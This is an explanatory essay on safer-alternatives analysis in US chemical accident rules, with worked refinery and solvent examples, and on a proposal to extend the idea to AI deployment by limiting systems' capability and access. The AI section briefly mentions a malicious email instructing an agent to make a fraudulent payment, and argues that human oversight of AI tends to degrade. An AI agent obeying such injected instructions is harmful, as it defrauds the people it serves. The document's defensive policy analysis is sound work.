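# Safer-Alternatives Analysis as a Model for Regulating AI Deployment

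## What a safer-alternatives analysis is

A safer-alternatives analysis is a documented comparison of a planned activity with less hazardous ways of achieving the same goal. Some chemical safety laws require a plant to do this analysis but not to adopt any of the alternatives it finds. Rules on artificial intelligence (AI) could in principle impose the same requirement, and its record in chemical safety is useful evidence of how well it would work for AI.

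The Blue Plains wastewater plant in Washington, D.C., faced the kind of choice that a safer-alternatives analysis covers. On 11 September 2001 it had six 90-ton railcars of chlorine and sulphur dioxide on site, four miles from the Capitol. Within 60 days the staff had removed the railcars and had a temporary system running on liquid bleach. In *Preventing Chemical Terrorism*, his testimony to Congress, George Hawkins, head of the utility that runs the plant, said the whole conversion cost $16.4 million and raised the yearly chemical bill from about $800,000 to over $2 million. He said it also meant that 1.7 million people living nearby no longer faced exposure to a gas release. According to the US government report *Securing Wastewater Facilities*, the White House Homeland Security Council estimated in 2004 that an attack that ruptured one chlorine railcar at an urban plant could kill up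 to 17,500 people.

### Hazard, risk and Kletz's principle

Engineers distinguish hazard from risk. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the chlorine in a railcar. Risk depends on both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. *Inherent Safety and Inherently Safer Reactions*, a set of university lecture slides by Citterio (2016), gives the usual formula as likelihood times magnitude.

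An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a tank rupture would kill 1,000 people and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening in any year, or 0.1 expected deaths a year. Better monitoring might reduce the chance to one in 100,000, or 0.01 expected deaths. Cutting the amount stored until a rupture could kill no more than 100 people gives the same 0.01 with the chance unchanged. The two changes reduce expected deaths equally, but with monitoring alone a rupture could still kill 1,000 people, and the one in 100,000 figure depends on the monitoring working.

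The monitoring is an add-on safeguard, meaning a barrier, alarm, filter or procedure that controls a hazard without removing it. Plant operators usually stack several, reasoning that they are unlikely to all fail at once. *Rethink your approach to process safety*, an article in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, credits this method with a significant improvement in the industry's safety record. It also notes that any layer can fail, and that the hazard is still there when enough of them do.

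Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, argued for tackling the hazard itself first. He set out the idea in a 1977 lecture, "What you don't have, can't leak", three years after an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. This account comes from the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), a study of a pesticide plant in West Virginia. Kletz questioned why plants stored such large quantities of flammable and toxic material, and why they ran at such high temperatures and pressures. In a later paper, *Inherently Safer Plants*, he described the aim as using so little of a hazardous material that it hardly matters if all of it escapes.

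A process is "inherently safer" if it contains less hazard, rather than more equipment to control the hazard. The term is always relative to a named alternative and a named hazard. A plant that keeps a smaller stock of a toxic chemical is inherently safer with respect to a leak on site, but it may need more deliveries by road or rail, which moves some of the danger to towns along the route. Kletz warned that such designs do not guarantee complete safety. According to the National Research Council's analysis, their particular advantage is that they can make the worst possible accident less severe than it would be at a plant that relies on controls alone.

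### Four strategies and an order of preference

Kletz called the strategies intensification, substitution, attenuation and limitation of effects. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, later gave them plainer names, according to Chemical Processing's *Use Elegant Design to Bolster Inherent Safety*. Regulators now use those names.

- Minimise: keep less of the dangerous thing. The plant at Bhopal, India, where a gas release killed close to 3,800 people in 1984, had stored methyl isocyanate, a chemical that it made only to use in the next step. Had it used the chemical as it was made, according to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe and not a hundred tons from a tank. A Texas plant does work this way, consuming its methyl isocyanate moments after producing it.
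- Substitute: use something milder. Manufacturers can make acrylonitrile, an ingredient of plastics, from acetylene and hydrogen cyanide, or by a second route from propylene, ammonia and oxygen. The second route carries much smaller explosion and toxicity hazards, as NSPE's *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer* explains.
- Moderate: keep the substance but use it in a less dangerous form or under gentler conditions. The example that AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives is dynamite, in which Alfred Nobel soaked nitroglycerine into an inert carrier.
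- Simplify: take out complication that gives people and equipment chances to fail. Kletz suggested storing non-flammable liquids in translucent plastic tanks, so that an operator can see the level and need not trust a gauge that may be out of order.

Chemical safety rules rank these strategies first, followed by passive, active and procedural measures. At a plant that uses a flammable solvent, the inherent measure is to replace the solvent with water. A passive measure is a dike around the storage tank, which confines a spill by its shape alone. An active measure is a sprinkler, which has to detect a fire and then work. A procedural measure is an operator trained to watch the level in the vessel and shut off the feed in time. The ranking favors measures that depend on fewer things working correctly when they are needed.

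The boundaries between the tiers are not always clear. Kletz classed fire insulation as passive but not inherent, because it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. Some engineers call a reactor built strong enough to contain a runaway reaction inherently safer, while others call it passive because the high pressure still occurs. Designers are meant to consider the tiers in order, but the National Research Council expected every real plant to end up with measures from all four.

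### Three duties: analyse, assess practicability, adopt

Laws on safer alternatives can impose up to three duties on a firm, which people often confuse. The first is to identify less hazardous options and compare them with the firm's plan. The second is to assess whether the firm could put an option in place, given its cost and the state of the technology. The third is to adopt an option. A law that doesn't impose the third duty is an analysis-only mandate. A duty to adopt normally comes with a feasibility clause, which uses a word such as "feasible", "practicable" or "reasonable" and allows the firm to decline.

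The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote all three duties into its chemical accident rules in 2024, though fewer plants had to assess practicability and implement measures than had to evaluate alternatives. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to amend those rules, would keep only the evaluation duty, and only for new processes. In the proposal, EPA estimates that evaluation costs the industry $18.5 million a year, practicability assessment $27.0 million and implementation $168.7 million. Even the 2024 implementation duty did not require the inherently safer option. A plant could meet it with one practicable passive measure, or with a similarly protective combination of active and procedural measures, so it could fulfil all three duties and still hold as much of the dangerous substance as before.

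*Chemical Plants Fail to Cut Hazards as Concerns of Terrorism Grow*, by the advocacy group Center for Effective Government, reports that a 1991 study recommended that Blue Plains replace chlorine with bleach. The plant did not switch until a decade later, after the September 2001 attacks. Hawkins confirms that a replacement project was in the ten-year capital plan before the attacks, but he told Congress that a federal mandate was unnecessary. An informal 2009 survey of wastewater agencies had found that 66% of respondents no longer used chlorine gas.

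Firms can pass over a safer option even when it is cheaper. Around 1990, Kletz gave the example of Higee, a compact rotating machine that could halve the capital cost of distillation equipment. Very few were in use, even in the company that invented it. Operating managers distrusted rotating machinery, and project engineers saw no reason to risk a delay for a saving that was small relative to the cost of the whole project. Companies organised around separate businesses often had no central department that could pay for a trial. A safer-alternatives analysis would not have removed these obstacles, but it might have forced someone to document them.

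Writing down the analysis has some value in itself. Bayer, the owner of the West Virginia plant, told the National Research Council committee that inherently safer processing was integral to its safety management. The committee found that Bayer had cut its stock of methyl isocyanate and moved storage underground, but it found no explicit use of the four strategies in Bayer's records. Whether anyone considered them depended on what the person running each review knew, and the committee thought the company could forget them over time.

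### The proposal for AI

An AI model is the trained program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An AI system is a model together with what surrounds it in use, such as the interface, the data it can reach and the filters on its output. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, an article that applies the study of industrial disasters to AI, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) also include the people, review procedures and incentives of the organisation. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending an email or changing a database entry. The developer, called the "provider" in the EU's AI Act, is the organisation that trains a model or places it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses a system in its own work.

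Under the proposal, before an AI system goes into use, someone documents whether a less capable system, a system with less access, or no AI at all would do the job. Suppose a housing association wants help with tenants' messages about repairs. The fullest option is an agent that reads tenants' files, answers their messages and books contractors. The same model could instead draft replies for a clerk to send, with no access to the files. A much weaker model could sort messages by department, and a web form with fixed categories would need no AI. Either the housing association, which is the deployer, or the firm that trained the model, which is the developer, could write the document. The proposal also leaves open whether whoever writes it would then have to adopt a safer alternative.

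The National Research Council found that inherently safer options for a chemical plant are easiest to adopt before anyone has chosen the technology, built the plant or made commitments to customers. Similarly, an AI deployer can most easily choose a safer option before it signs a contract and reorganises the work around the agent.

Nobody appears to have proposed exactly this duty for AI in print, though an obscure proposal may well exist. Several works come close. *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, a blog post that describes itself as a thought experiment, borrows registration, standard tests and the sharing of test data from chemicals law, but not the comparison with alternatives. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) applies inherently safe design to AI by advising engineers to use models that people can interpret and to leave out input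 features that have no causal link to the outcome. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) applies the discipline of system safety, whose tasks include eliminating hazards, to AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts an established method of hazard analysis to AI, which would help identify the hazards.

### Where the analogy holds and where it strains

The analogy is clearest for access. An agent with no credentials for the payment system cannot make a fraudulent payment through it, even if a malicious email tells it to, just as a chemical that isn't there cannot leak. A filter that screens the agent's messages is an active safeguard, and a clerk who approves each message is a procedural one. Kroll and colleagues argue that AI research and development neglects designing hazards out and relies instead on filters, guard models and human oversight.

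They also give a reason to rank human oversight low. In 2018 an Uber automated driving system failed to recognise a cyclist and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who was in the car to catch such errors, with negligent homicide, but people who only monitor a machine tend to grow complacent and lose track of the situation. The clerk approving a few hundred drafts a day is in much the same position.

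The same article argues that safety is a property of the whole system, because accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. A weak model with write access to every tenant's file could do more damage than a strong one that only drafts text. An analysis that ranked options by model power alone would miss this.

The main difficulty in applying this analysis to AI is that the useful ability and the dangerous one are often the same. A system that is good at finding security flaws in its owner's software, so that staff can repair them, is also good at finding flaws in other people's software. Chlorine gas endangered the neighbours of Blue Plains because it could drift off the site as a cloud, but that property did nothing for the water, and bleach disinfects without it. The nearest chemical parallel to AI is petrol. An engineer cannot design away its flammability, as AIChE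 notes, but can reduce the quantity in process and use safer equipment to handle it. For AI, that would mean leaving the ability in place and limiting what the system can reach.

How much this matters depends on the task. Sorting repair requests does not require the ability to write attack code, so a general-purpose model with that ability adds hazard for no benefit. But the model's general ability may be part of what lets it understand a confused message from a distressed tenant, so needed and surplus abilities do not separate cleanly. A deployer who prefers the stronger system can nearly always say, often truthfully, that the weaker one does the job less well. Under an adoption duty, that claim would bear directly on the feasibility clause, and the outcome would depend heavily on whoever judges it.

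## How the analysis is done under chemical safety law

EPA has added safer-alternatives analysis to its chemical accident rules twice since 2017, removed it once, and proposed in February 2026 to remove most of it again. These rules, called the Risk Management Program, cover sites that hold more than a set quantity of a listed dangerous substance. No plant has yet had to do the analysis under any version of the federal rule, so the working examples are in New Jersey and California.

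### The federal rule, 1996 to 2027

In 1995, while drafting the original programme, EPA asked for comments on requiring safer-alternatives analysis and decided against it. The 1996 rule required operators of covered sites to model their worst possible release, review their accident history, run a prevention programme, plan for emergencies and send EPA a summary. It did not require them to consider whether they could do their work with less of the dangerous substance.

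The 2017 rule added that question in the last days of the Obama administration. The next administration delayed the rule. A federal appeals court struck down the delay in August 2018 but confirmed that EPA could still amend the rule's content. In December 2019, before any plant had to comply with the analysis requirement, EPA removed it on the grounds that places with similar rules had no lower accident rates than the country as a whole. According to EPA's history of the programme, most of the key 2017 provisions never went into effect.

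The 2024 rule brought the analysis back and required some plants to adopt safer measures. Plants have until 10 May 2027 to comply. In February 2026 EPA proposed to drop the analysis for every existing plant and keep an evaluation for new processes. It later extended the comment period to 11 May 2026 (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, 2026). After the comment period closed, the law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* that it expected a final rule later in the year. EPA does not appear to have issued one by early October 2026.

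Until EPA finalizes its proposal, the 2024 rule is the law, and plants must comply by May 2027. EPA wants to finish before then, according to Trinity Consultants' *EPA Proposes Update to Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule* (2026). If it does, existing plants will not have to do the evaluation. New processes will need one only if they start operating three years or more after the final rule takes effect, which means late 2029 at the earliest. A lawsuit is likely either way. Industry, state governments and environmental groups have challenged each version of the rule, and Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) describes most of those cases as pending but dormant. Refineries therefore have to prepare for a requirement that may be withdrawn a few months before it applies.

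### The procedure, step by step

A site falls under the programme if one of its processes holds more than the threshold amount of a listed substance, which for hydrofluoric acid is 1,000 pounds. EPA had about 11,500 sites on its register in 2023. It sorts their processes into three levels. Program 1 has the fewest requirements and covers processes with no recent accident that had off-site effects and no school, hospital or similar place within reach of the worst possible release. Program 3 has the most requirements and covers processes that come under the federal workplace standard on process safety or belong to certain industries. Program 2 covers the rest. Every version of the safer-alternatives requirement has applied only to Program 3 processes.

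The versions then narrow the group in different ways. The 2017 rule picked three industries: paper, petroleum and coal products, and chemicals. The 2024 rule dropped paper, and required every Program 3 process in the other two industries to go through an evaluation. It reserved the heavier duties, practicability assessment and adoption, for plants that met any one of three conditions:

- the plant is a refinery that uses hydrofluoric acid in a process called alkylation;
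- it stands within a mile of another covered petroleum or chemical plant;
- it has had a reportable accident since its last hazard analysis.

EPA counts 662 sites in this group. It based the one-mile figure on the median distance between such plants and their nearest neighbours, so the condition would cover roughly half of them whatever their safety record. EPA now calls the one-mile condition an undue burden, and says it knows of no accident at one of these plants that caused a release at a neighbouring one. The 2026 proposal drops all three conditions and would cover any industry, but only new processes.

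The plant does the analysis itself, as part of the process hazard analysis that the programme already required. The standing rules call for a team with expertise in engineering and operations, including at least one employee with experience of that particular process and one member who knows the method of study. For new processes, the 2026 proposal describes a team that knows process safety and equipment design, which makes sense because nobody has yet run the process. EPA has also asked whether it needs to specify a team at all. No version requires an outsider, so the people who list the alternatives can all work for the company that has already chosen, or is about to choose, one of them.

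Next, the team lists the hazards. In a common method, the hazard and operability study, members go through the plant drawings one section at a time and ask what would happen if, for example, the flow stopped, ran backwards or doubled. For each answer they record the cause, the consequence, the existing safeguards and any recommendation. A pump seal that could leak acid would get its own entry. Besides asking which safeguard would catch the leak, the safer-alternatives rules require the team to ask whether the plant needs the acid, or that much of it.

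Under the 2024 text, the team must "consider and document" measures in an order of preference, and it may combine measures to reach the reduction in risk that the plant wants. A team can consider replacing the acid, record why it decided against it, and settle on better alarms. The federal text sets no minimum number of alternatives and does not require the team to find out what other companies have done, so a thin list can satisfy it.

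After identifying inherently safer options, every plant covered by the 2017 rule had to evaluate and document whether they were practicable. The 2024 rule kept that requirement for the smaller group only, and the 2026 proposal would abolish it. EPA argues that an assessment without a duty to act on the result is paperwork that would not protect anyone. This argument fits poorly with the rest of the proposal, which keeps an evaluation that also carries no duty to act. EPA would presumably answer that an evaluation made at the design stage can still change the design.

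Only the 2024 rule required plants to adopt a safer measure, and only for the smaller group. A passive measure or its equivalent was enough. The duty applied to each analysis, and plants must redo the hazard analysis at least every five years, so the rule would in principle have required another measure each time, as long as a practicable one remained. The 2026 proposal replaces this cycle with a single evaluation before the process is built.

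The plant keeps the full study, and EPA receives a summary in the plant's risk management plan. Under the 2026 proposal, the summary would be more detailed for the few processes still covered, listing which kinds of safer design the plant had considered, which it had adopted, and whether cost or technical infeasibility had ruled out the others. EPA says it wants this information because there is too little data on existing state and local programmes to judge whether they work. The information is sensible to collect, but it would come only from new processes, where change is cheapest, so it would reveal little about why existing plants decline safer designs.

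Neighbours see much less. The 2024 rule gave people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant the right to request certain hazard information. EPA proposes to replace that right with a public website that lists each site's substances, safety data sheets, accident history, emergency arrangements and scheduled exercises, but not its alternatives analysis. Security is part of the reason for caution. When EPA cut back public access in 2019, it relied on a 2000 Justice Department study, which found that public facts become more useful to an attacker once somebody gathers them in one place. An account of why a plant still holds a toxic gas, and what would happen if the tank failed, would clearly gather such facts in one place.

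### New Jersey, Contra Costa County and California

The state and local rules follow much the same steps, but differ in what the firm must do at the end.

New Jersey adopted its rule in 2008 under the state's Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act. A firm must convene a team of qualified experts in fields the rule specifies, from chemistry to maintenance. The team must identify inherently safer alternatives under headings that match the four strategies, and the firm must determine whether they are feasible. The firm then sends the state a report listing the measures already in place, the new ones it has found, those it will adopt and when, and those it judges infeasible and why. It repeats the review on the same five-year cycle as its hazard analysis. The rule mandates only analysis, but it is stricter than the federal versions because a state official receives the reasons for each refusal.

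Contra Costa County, on San Francisco Bay, has several refineries and chemical plants, and has had an Industrial Safety Ordinance since 1999. The ordinance requires plants to "consider" inherently safer systems when they respond to hazard analysis findings and when they design new processes, and then to "select and implement" those systems to the greatest extent feasible. A plant that concludes an option is not feasible must document the basis for that conclusion in meaningful detail.

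California wrote its refinery rules after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery led thousands of residents to seek medical treatment. Two parallel sets of rules, one for worker safety and one for accidental releases, took effect in October 2017. They require refineries to do a separate study, called a hierarchy of hazard controls analysis, for existing processes as well as new designs and major changes. The team doing the study must look for inherently safer measures that other refineries or related industries have already adopted. It must rank its recommendations, beginning with those that eliminate a hazard. The refinery must then implement them unless it shows in writing that a recommendation rests on factual errors, has nothing to do with process safety, or is infeasible. Cost alone does not make a recommendation infeasible.

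| Rule | Who must do the analysis | Operative verbs | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal, 2017 (never applied) | Program 3 paper, petroleum and chemical processes | evaluate, document | None |
| Federal, 2024 (due May 2027) | Program 3 petroleum and chemical processes | consider, document | None |
| Federal, 2024, smaller group | Hydrofluoric acid refineries, plants with close neighbours, plants with a recent accident | also assess practicability, implement | One passive measure or equivalent |
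| Federal, 2026 proposal | New Program 3 processes | consider, document | None |
| New Jersey, 2008 | Plants above state thresholds | identify, determine, report | None |
| Contra Costa County | Plants under the county ordinance | consider, select, implement | To the greatest extent feasible |
| California, 2017 | Refineries | recommend in ranked order, implement | Unless the refinery justifies a refusal in writing |

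The two strong rules differ in where the burden falls. Contra Costa's duty is broad but lets the plant decide what is feasible, subject to the county's review. California makes each recommendation binding by default, so a refinery that does nothing is in breach. The team's choice of what to recommend therefore carries real weight, which may give a company some reason to prefer a team that recommends cautiously.

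### A refinery that uses hydrofluoric acid

Alkylation makes a high-octane ingredient of petrol by joining small hydrocarbon molecules, and it needs a strong acid as the catalyst. Many refineries use hydrofluoric acid, which EPA describes as lethal at 30 parts per million. EPA's accident records include 43 petroleum sites with hydrofluoric acid alkylation units. The agency accepts that refineries have successfully used potentially safer substitutes, including sulphuric acid, solid acid catalysts, and ionic liquids, which are salts in liquid form. Chevron and Honeywell announced the first commercial ionic liquid unit in 2021.

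EPA found estimates of $50 million to $900 million for modifying or replacing a hydrofluoric acid unit. The range is wide partly because it covers both modification and replacement, so it is of little use to an individual refinery estimating its own costs. In its 2026 proposal, EPA uses the $900 million figure in its argument and mentions the $50 million figure only in a footnote.

A hypothetical refinery has used hydrofluoric acid in its alkylation unit for decades. Its options include switching to one of the three substitutes, keeping less acid in the unit, building a barrier to limit how far a spill can spread, installing acid detectors that trigger water sprays, and tightening the procedure for unloading deliveries.

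Before 2017, federal law required this refinery to study how its unit could fail and to control those failures, but the refinery could comply without mentioning sulphuric acid.

If the 2017 rule had taken effect, the refinery would have had to analyse the substitutes and record whether each inherently safer option was practicable, but it could then have kept the unit as it was. After the 2019 rescission, it did not have to do this analysis, though EPA could press for safer technology at a particular site through enforcement.

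The 2024 rule puts the refinery in the smaller group automatically because of the acid. By May 2027 it would have to evaluate its options, assess whether the inherently safer ones are practicable, and implement at least one measure. The spill barrier might well be enough. If the refinery chose detectors and sprays together with a better unloading procedure, it would have to show that the combination reduces risk at least as much as a passive measure would. The rule does not require it to change the acid, even if its own assessment finds a change practicable.

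EPA nevertheless argues in the 2026 proposal that these duties could lead refineries to consider fewer of the costlier options, even when those are more effective. The worry is plausible where a firm that finds an option "practicable" must then pay for it. It is less plausible under the 2024 rule, which would let a refinery find ionic liquids practicable and still build the barrier instead. The refinery would, however, have signed a document admitting that it could have removed the hazard, and that legal risk might deter it more than the cost.

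The 2026 proposal would exempt the existing unit from the analysis. If the refinery built a new alkylation unit, it would have to consider the substitutes and document its reasoning, but it would not have to assess whether they were practicable or adopt one. EPA would rely on inspections and enforcement for everything else. That approach can produce a requirement suited to one site, but it normally starts after an accident or a failed inspection.

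The same refinery would face stricter rules in California. Its team would have to look at what other refineries have achieved, and would almost certainly notice sulphuric acid. If the team recommended switching to it, the refinery could not refuse on the ground of cost alone. In New Jersey the refinery could refuse, but it would have to send the state its justification.

### Why EPA prefers the design stage

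EPA has held since 1995 that these analyses are "probably best conducted during the design of new processes". Industry told the agency at the time that designers often did them already to find cheap ways to improve safety. EPA also cites the National Research Council's finding, from the Bayer study, that safer options are easiest to adopt early.

That does not justify exempting existing plants, and EPA does not quite claim it does. EPA concedes in the same proposal that many inherently safer options may still be practicable after the initial design. It argues mainly that the requirement would burden existing plants, most of which have had no recent accident, and that their owners are best placed to decide when to change. The Blue Plains conversion took 60 days once the utility had a reason to hurry, which shows that an operating plant can sometimes remove a hazard quickly.

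Limiting the duty to new designs may also achieve little. If designers already routinely compare alternatives, the rule will mostly make them write down what they were doing anyway. EPA seems to accept this. It has asked whether to require practicability assessments for new processes too, and expects this would add no burden because the work is probably already part of design.

Such a rule also has to define "new". EPA proposes to cover newly designed and built processes, whether at an existing site or a new one, and asks for other suggestions. It does not specify how much of an old unit a company can rebuild before the unit counts as new. California avoids some of this problem by also requiring the analysis for major changes. The question would come up more often for AI, because a supplier can replace the model behind a product in an afternoon without changing the contract or the task.

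EPA has also asked for views on a middle option that would keep an adoption duty for existing processes of "heightened risk". Possible signs of heightened risk include an accident that injured people off-site, an accident the plant failed to report, and several serious violations found in one inspection. A plant could apply to the head of EPA for an exemption if it showed that it was dealing with the risk another way.

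## Judging which option is safer and whether it is feasible

Before a plant can decline an alternative or ask for an exemption like that one, it has to judge whether the alternative is safer and whether it could reasonably adopt it. Engineers can disagree about both in good faith, and a firm that does not want to change can usually find an argument on one or the other. A rule therefore needs to set out how to make each judgement.

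### Safer than what, and for whom

In 2009 the US Department of Homeland Security asked for a definition of inherently safer technology that would let officials compare and quantify different ways of making, moving, storing and using a chemical, and select the safest. The experts who took on the work did not produce a method for doing this. Under the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Definition for Inherently Safer Technology in Production, Transportation, Storage, and Use* (2010), anyone who calls a technology inherently safer has to name the alternative, the hazard, where the hazard is and who might be exposed.

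The center's example is a plant that can receive a toxic gas either in ten one-ton cylinders or in one ten-ton truckload. The cylinders are safer for people living several miles away, because the largest possible release is smaller. The truck is safer for the operators, because they have to connect and disconnect one container instead of ten. Further engineering study would not settle which option is safer, since each group is right about its own exposure.

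A single safety score would not settle which option is safer. Calculating one requires weighting fires, explosions, poisoning and environmental damage, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety found no consensus on how to measure inherent safety. The Center suggested that a firm might rank its options separately for each hazard and then use decision analysis to choose between them. Someone still has to decide how much each hazard matters, but other people can see the decision.

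Hendershot and Berger (2006), in *Inherently Safer Design and Chemical Plant Security and Safety*, gave the US Senate several examples of such conflicts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) seemed safe for refrigerators because they do not burn and are not acutely poisonous, but scientists later found that they cause long-term environmental damage. Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), used in electrical transformers because they do not burn, turned out to be seriously toxic. Dennis Hendershot had also described replacing a large batch reactor with a much smaller continuous one, which took several years of research, then another year and millions of dollars to build. He later co-wrote a paper showing that the small reactor could respond less safely to a disturbance, such as a feed pump losing power.

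The CFC case is a reason to repeat the analysis as knowledge grows, since no comparison could have included the damage from CFCs before anyone knew about it. Hendershot found the reactor's weakness by analysing it, which is a point in favour of analysis.

Hendershot and Berger worked for the Center for Chemical Process Safety, which chemical companies sponsor, and they doubted that a law could require safer technology. They questioned who would decide which option was safer, arguing that the people who invent and run a process know it far better than any regulator. That is surely true of how a reactor behaves, but it doesn't help with the cylinders and the truck, where people disagree about whose exposure counts for more. A plant's engineers have no special authority on that, and their employer has an interest in the answer.

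Hendershot and Berger also pointed out that high-speed trains cannot crash into buildings from the air, yet nobody requires airlines to consider rail and justify not switching to it. Air travel has an excellent safety record because airlines control the hazard well. This is a good argument against a duty to adopt safer options that ignores how well a firm's controls work. It is a weaker argument against requiring firms to write down the comparison, although Hendershot and Berger objected to that too, because they thought the paperwork would not improve security.

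### Ammonia and chlorine in New Jersey

Some plant operators in New Jersey reported considering a safer substitute and rejecting it. Many food plants and cold stores use ammonia as a refrigerant, and a large leak can poison workers and neighbours. Operators of sixteen such plants sent reviews to the state between 2016 and mid-2021, according to the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Implementation Summary/Update* (2022).

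Several plants rejected two families of synthetic refrigerant, hydrochlorofluorocarbons and hydrofluorocarbons, because these can warm the climate, deplete the ozone layer or both. The choice is between a small chance of a severe accident near the plant and a small but certain contribution to a worldwide problem. A safety engineer and a climate official might reasonably rank the options in opposite orders.

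Several plants also identified carbon dioxide systems, or systems that combine carbon dioxide with ammonia, and rejected them too. Their reasons were the high cost of replacing a whole refrigeration system and the hazards of carbon dioxide itself, including higher operating pressures and a greater danger of asphyxiation.

A rule should make firms report the cost, which affects feasibility, separately from the new hazards, which affect safety. A plant that rejects carbon dioxide because of the price may decide differently when its old system wears out and it has to buy a new one anyway, but cheaper equipment will not change the answer for a plant that rejects it as more dangerous. The new hazards also fall mainly on people inside the building, whereas an ammonia cloud can drift beyond the fence. A plant could therefore be right that carbon dioxide is worse for its workers, yet put its neighbours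 at greater risk by keeping ammonia.

Water treatment plants face a similar problem with chlorine. Of the nine water and wastewater plants that reported in the same period, those that used chlorine or ozone kept identifying alternatives, but none reported plans to switch. They often said the common substitutes were less effective or caused other problems that the department's summary does not specify.

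Less effective disinfection is also a safety problem, since it could expose people to disease. A drinking water plant that keeps using chlorine may be protecting a whole city's customers at some risk to people nearby. It may also just not want to rebuild. Blue Plains, a wastewater plant, switched to bleach, but manufacturers generally make bleach from chlorine, so some of the hazard moves to the manufacturer's site. A reader would need the disinfection results and the quantities of chemicals involved to tell whether a plant faces a real safety tradeoff or is only reluctant to change.

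Whether an option is safer depends on what it is compared with. New Jersey lists ozone as an extraordinarily hazardous substance, but it also counts ozone treatment as inherently safer technology because the plant generates the gas on site and uses it up continuously. The possible release is much smaller than from a tank of chlorine, though ozone is still more hazardous than a treatment that needs no toxic gas.

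### Contradictory answers for different causes

EPA relies on conflicts of this kind in its 2026 proposal to abolish practicability assessments. It argues that the result of an analysis depends on which cause of accident the team considers, such as equipment failure, a natural disaster, human error or sabotage, so the same process could give "different, and perhaps contradictory, results". A measure that is practicable for one cause may not reduce overall risk the most, and may increase another risk. EPA concludes that a duty to weigh these trade-offs "lacks clarity for compliance".

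The conflict can happen. Bayer moved its methyl isocyanate storage underground, which would protect a tank from a vehicle or an attacker but could make corrosion harder to spot. A team worried about sabotage would favour burying the tank, while a team worried about slow leaks might prefer to keep it visible.

One reply is that a rule can name the hazard that firms have to compare. The Center for Chemical Process Safety already treats a comparison as incomplete unless it names the hazard. For a refinery with hydrofluoric acid, the rule could specify how many people would be exposed to a lethal concentration if the largest vessel emptied. That number is the same whether an earthquake, a tired operator or a saboteur breaks the vessel, so most of the contradiction disappears. Sites in EPA's programme already have to model their worst possible release, so most of the data exist.

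The drawback of naming one hazard is that firms will reduce it and may neglect others. A plant told to minimise the largest release would choose the ten cylinders, and its operators would have to make ten connections. The rule could then require the firm to report whether its preferred option makes things worse for any other group. This would disclose the conflict without resolving it, but the regulator would have publicly decided which hazard comes first before any firm began its analysis.

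EPA's broader worry is risk shifting, in which removing one hazard creates another. It says a new chemical or redesigned process can bring dangers that the team does not recognise at the time, and that a safer technology does not automatically address the root cause of accidents. Both points are fair, but they are stronger objections to compulsory adoption than to a written comparison. EPA also uses them against the practicability assessment, although a team that has to assess trade-offs is more likely to notice a shifted risk.

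Under the enforcement approach that EPA prefers, an inspector would still have to judge which option is safer, one site at a time. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), written by former EPA staff, reports that EPA had about 35 qualified inspectors for more than 11,000 facilities in 2020. The usual goal was to inspect about 3% of sites a year. At that rate, visiting every site once would take more than 30 years. A new inspector typically needs two years or more in the field before judging a complex process alone.

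The former staff do not address the argument about contradictory results. They reply mainly that accidents at regulated plants cause about $540 million of damage a year, and that operators of older plants do not examine safer options unless a rule requires it. In Earthjustice's *Comments of Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment* (2026), a coalition of community, health and environmental groups asks EPA to keep the practicability assessment and to require firms to report when they decline a safer measure.

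### Four tests of feasibility

Once a firm accepts that an option is safer, its right to refuse that option depends on the feasibility clause, which can be read as setting quite different tests.

The strictest test for the firm is technical possibility, under which an alternative is feasible if it would work. California's refinery rules come close, since a refinery cannot reject an alternative on cost alone. Under a more lenient test, the firm must be able to pay for the alternative without a serious loss of profit. Under a plain cost-benefit test, the harm avoided must be worth more than the cost. EU chemicals law uses the term "suitable" alternative, which the EU's courts have had to interpret.

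British workplace law uses the standard of what is "reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when an unsupported roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may decline a measure only by proving that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so a measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than the harm it prevents. The law does not specify what ratio of cost to risk counts as grossly disproportionate.

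A hypothetical plant can replace a toxic solvent with a milder one for an extra $300,000 a year. Its engineers estimate a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a release that would do $150 million of harm. The switch would remove that risk, avoiding $150,000 of expected harm a year. The plant makes a profit of $4 million a year. In this example, a cost is "grossly disproportionate" if it is more than three times the benefit.

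| Test | Calculation | May the plant refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical possibility | Similar plants already use the milder solvent | No |
| No serious loss of profit | $300,000 is 7.5% of profit | Probably not |
| Benefits above costs | $150,000 is less than $300,000 | Yes |
| Reasonably practicable, with a limit of three times the benefit | $300,000 is less than $450,000 | No |

The profit test does not depend on how dangerous the plant is. A smaller plant with the same solvent and neighbours but a profit of $500,000 would lose 60% of that profit by switching, and could probably refuse. The hazard would then remain at the firm with less money to control it.

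The other two money tests depend on the one in 1,000 estimate, which nobody can check against experience at a single plant. If the true chance is one in 400, the expected harm is $375,000 a year and the switch passes even the plain cost-benefit test. If it is one in 4,000, the expected harm is $37,500 a year, an eighth of the cost, and the switch fails both tests. The plant's own engineers make the estimate, and either figure could look reasonable.

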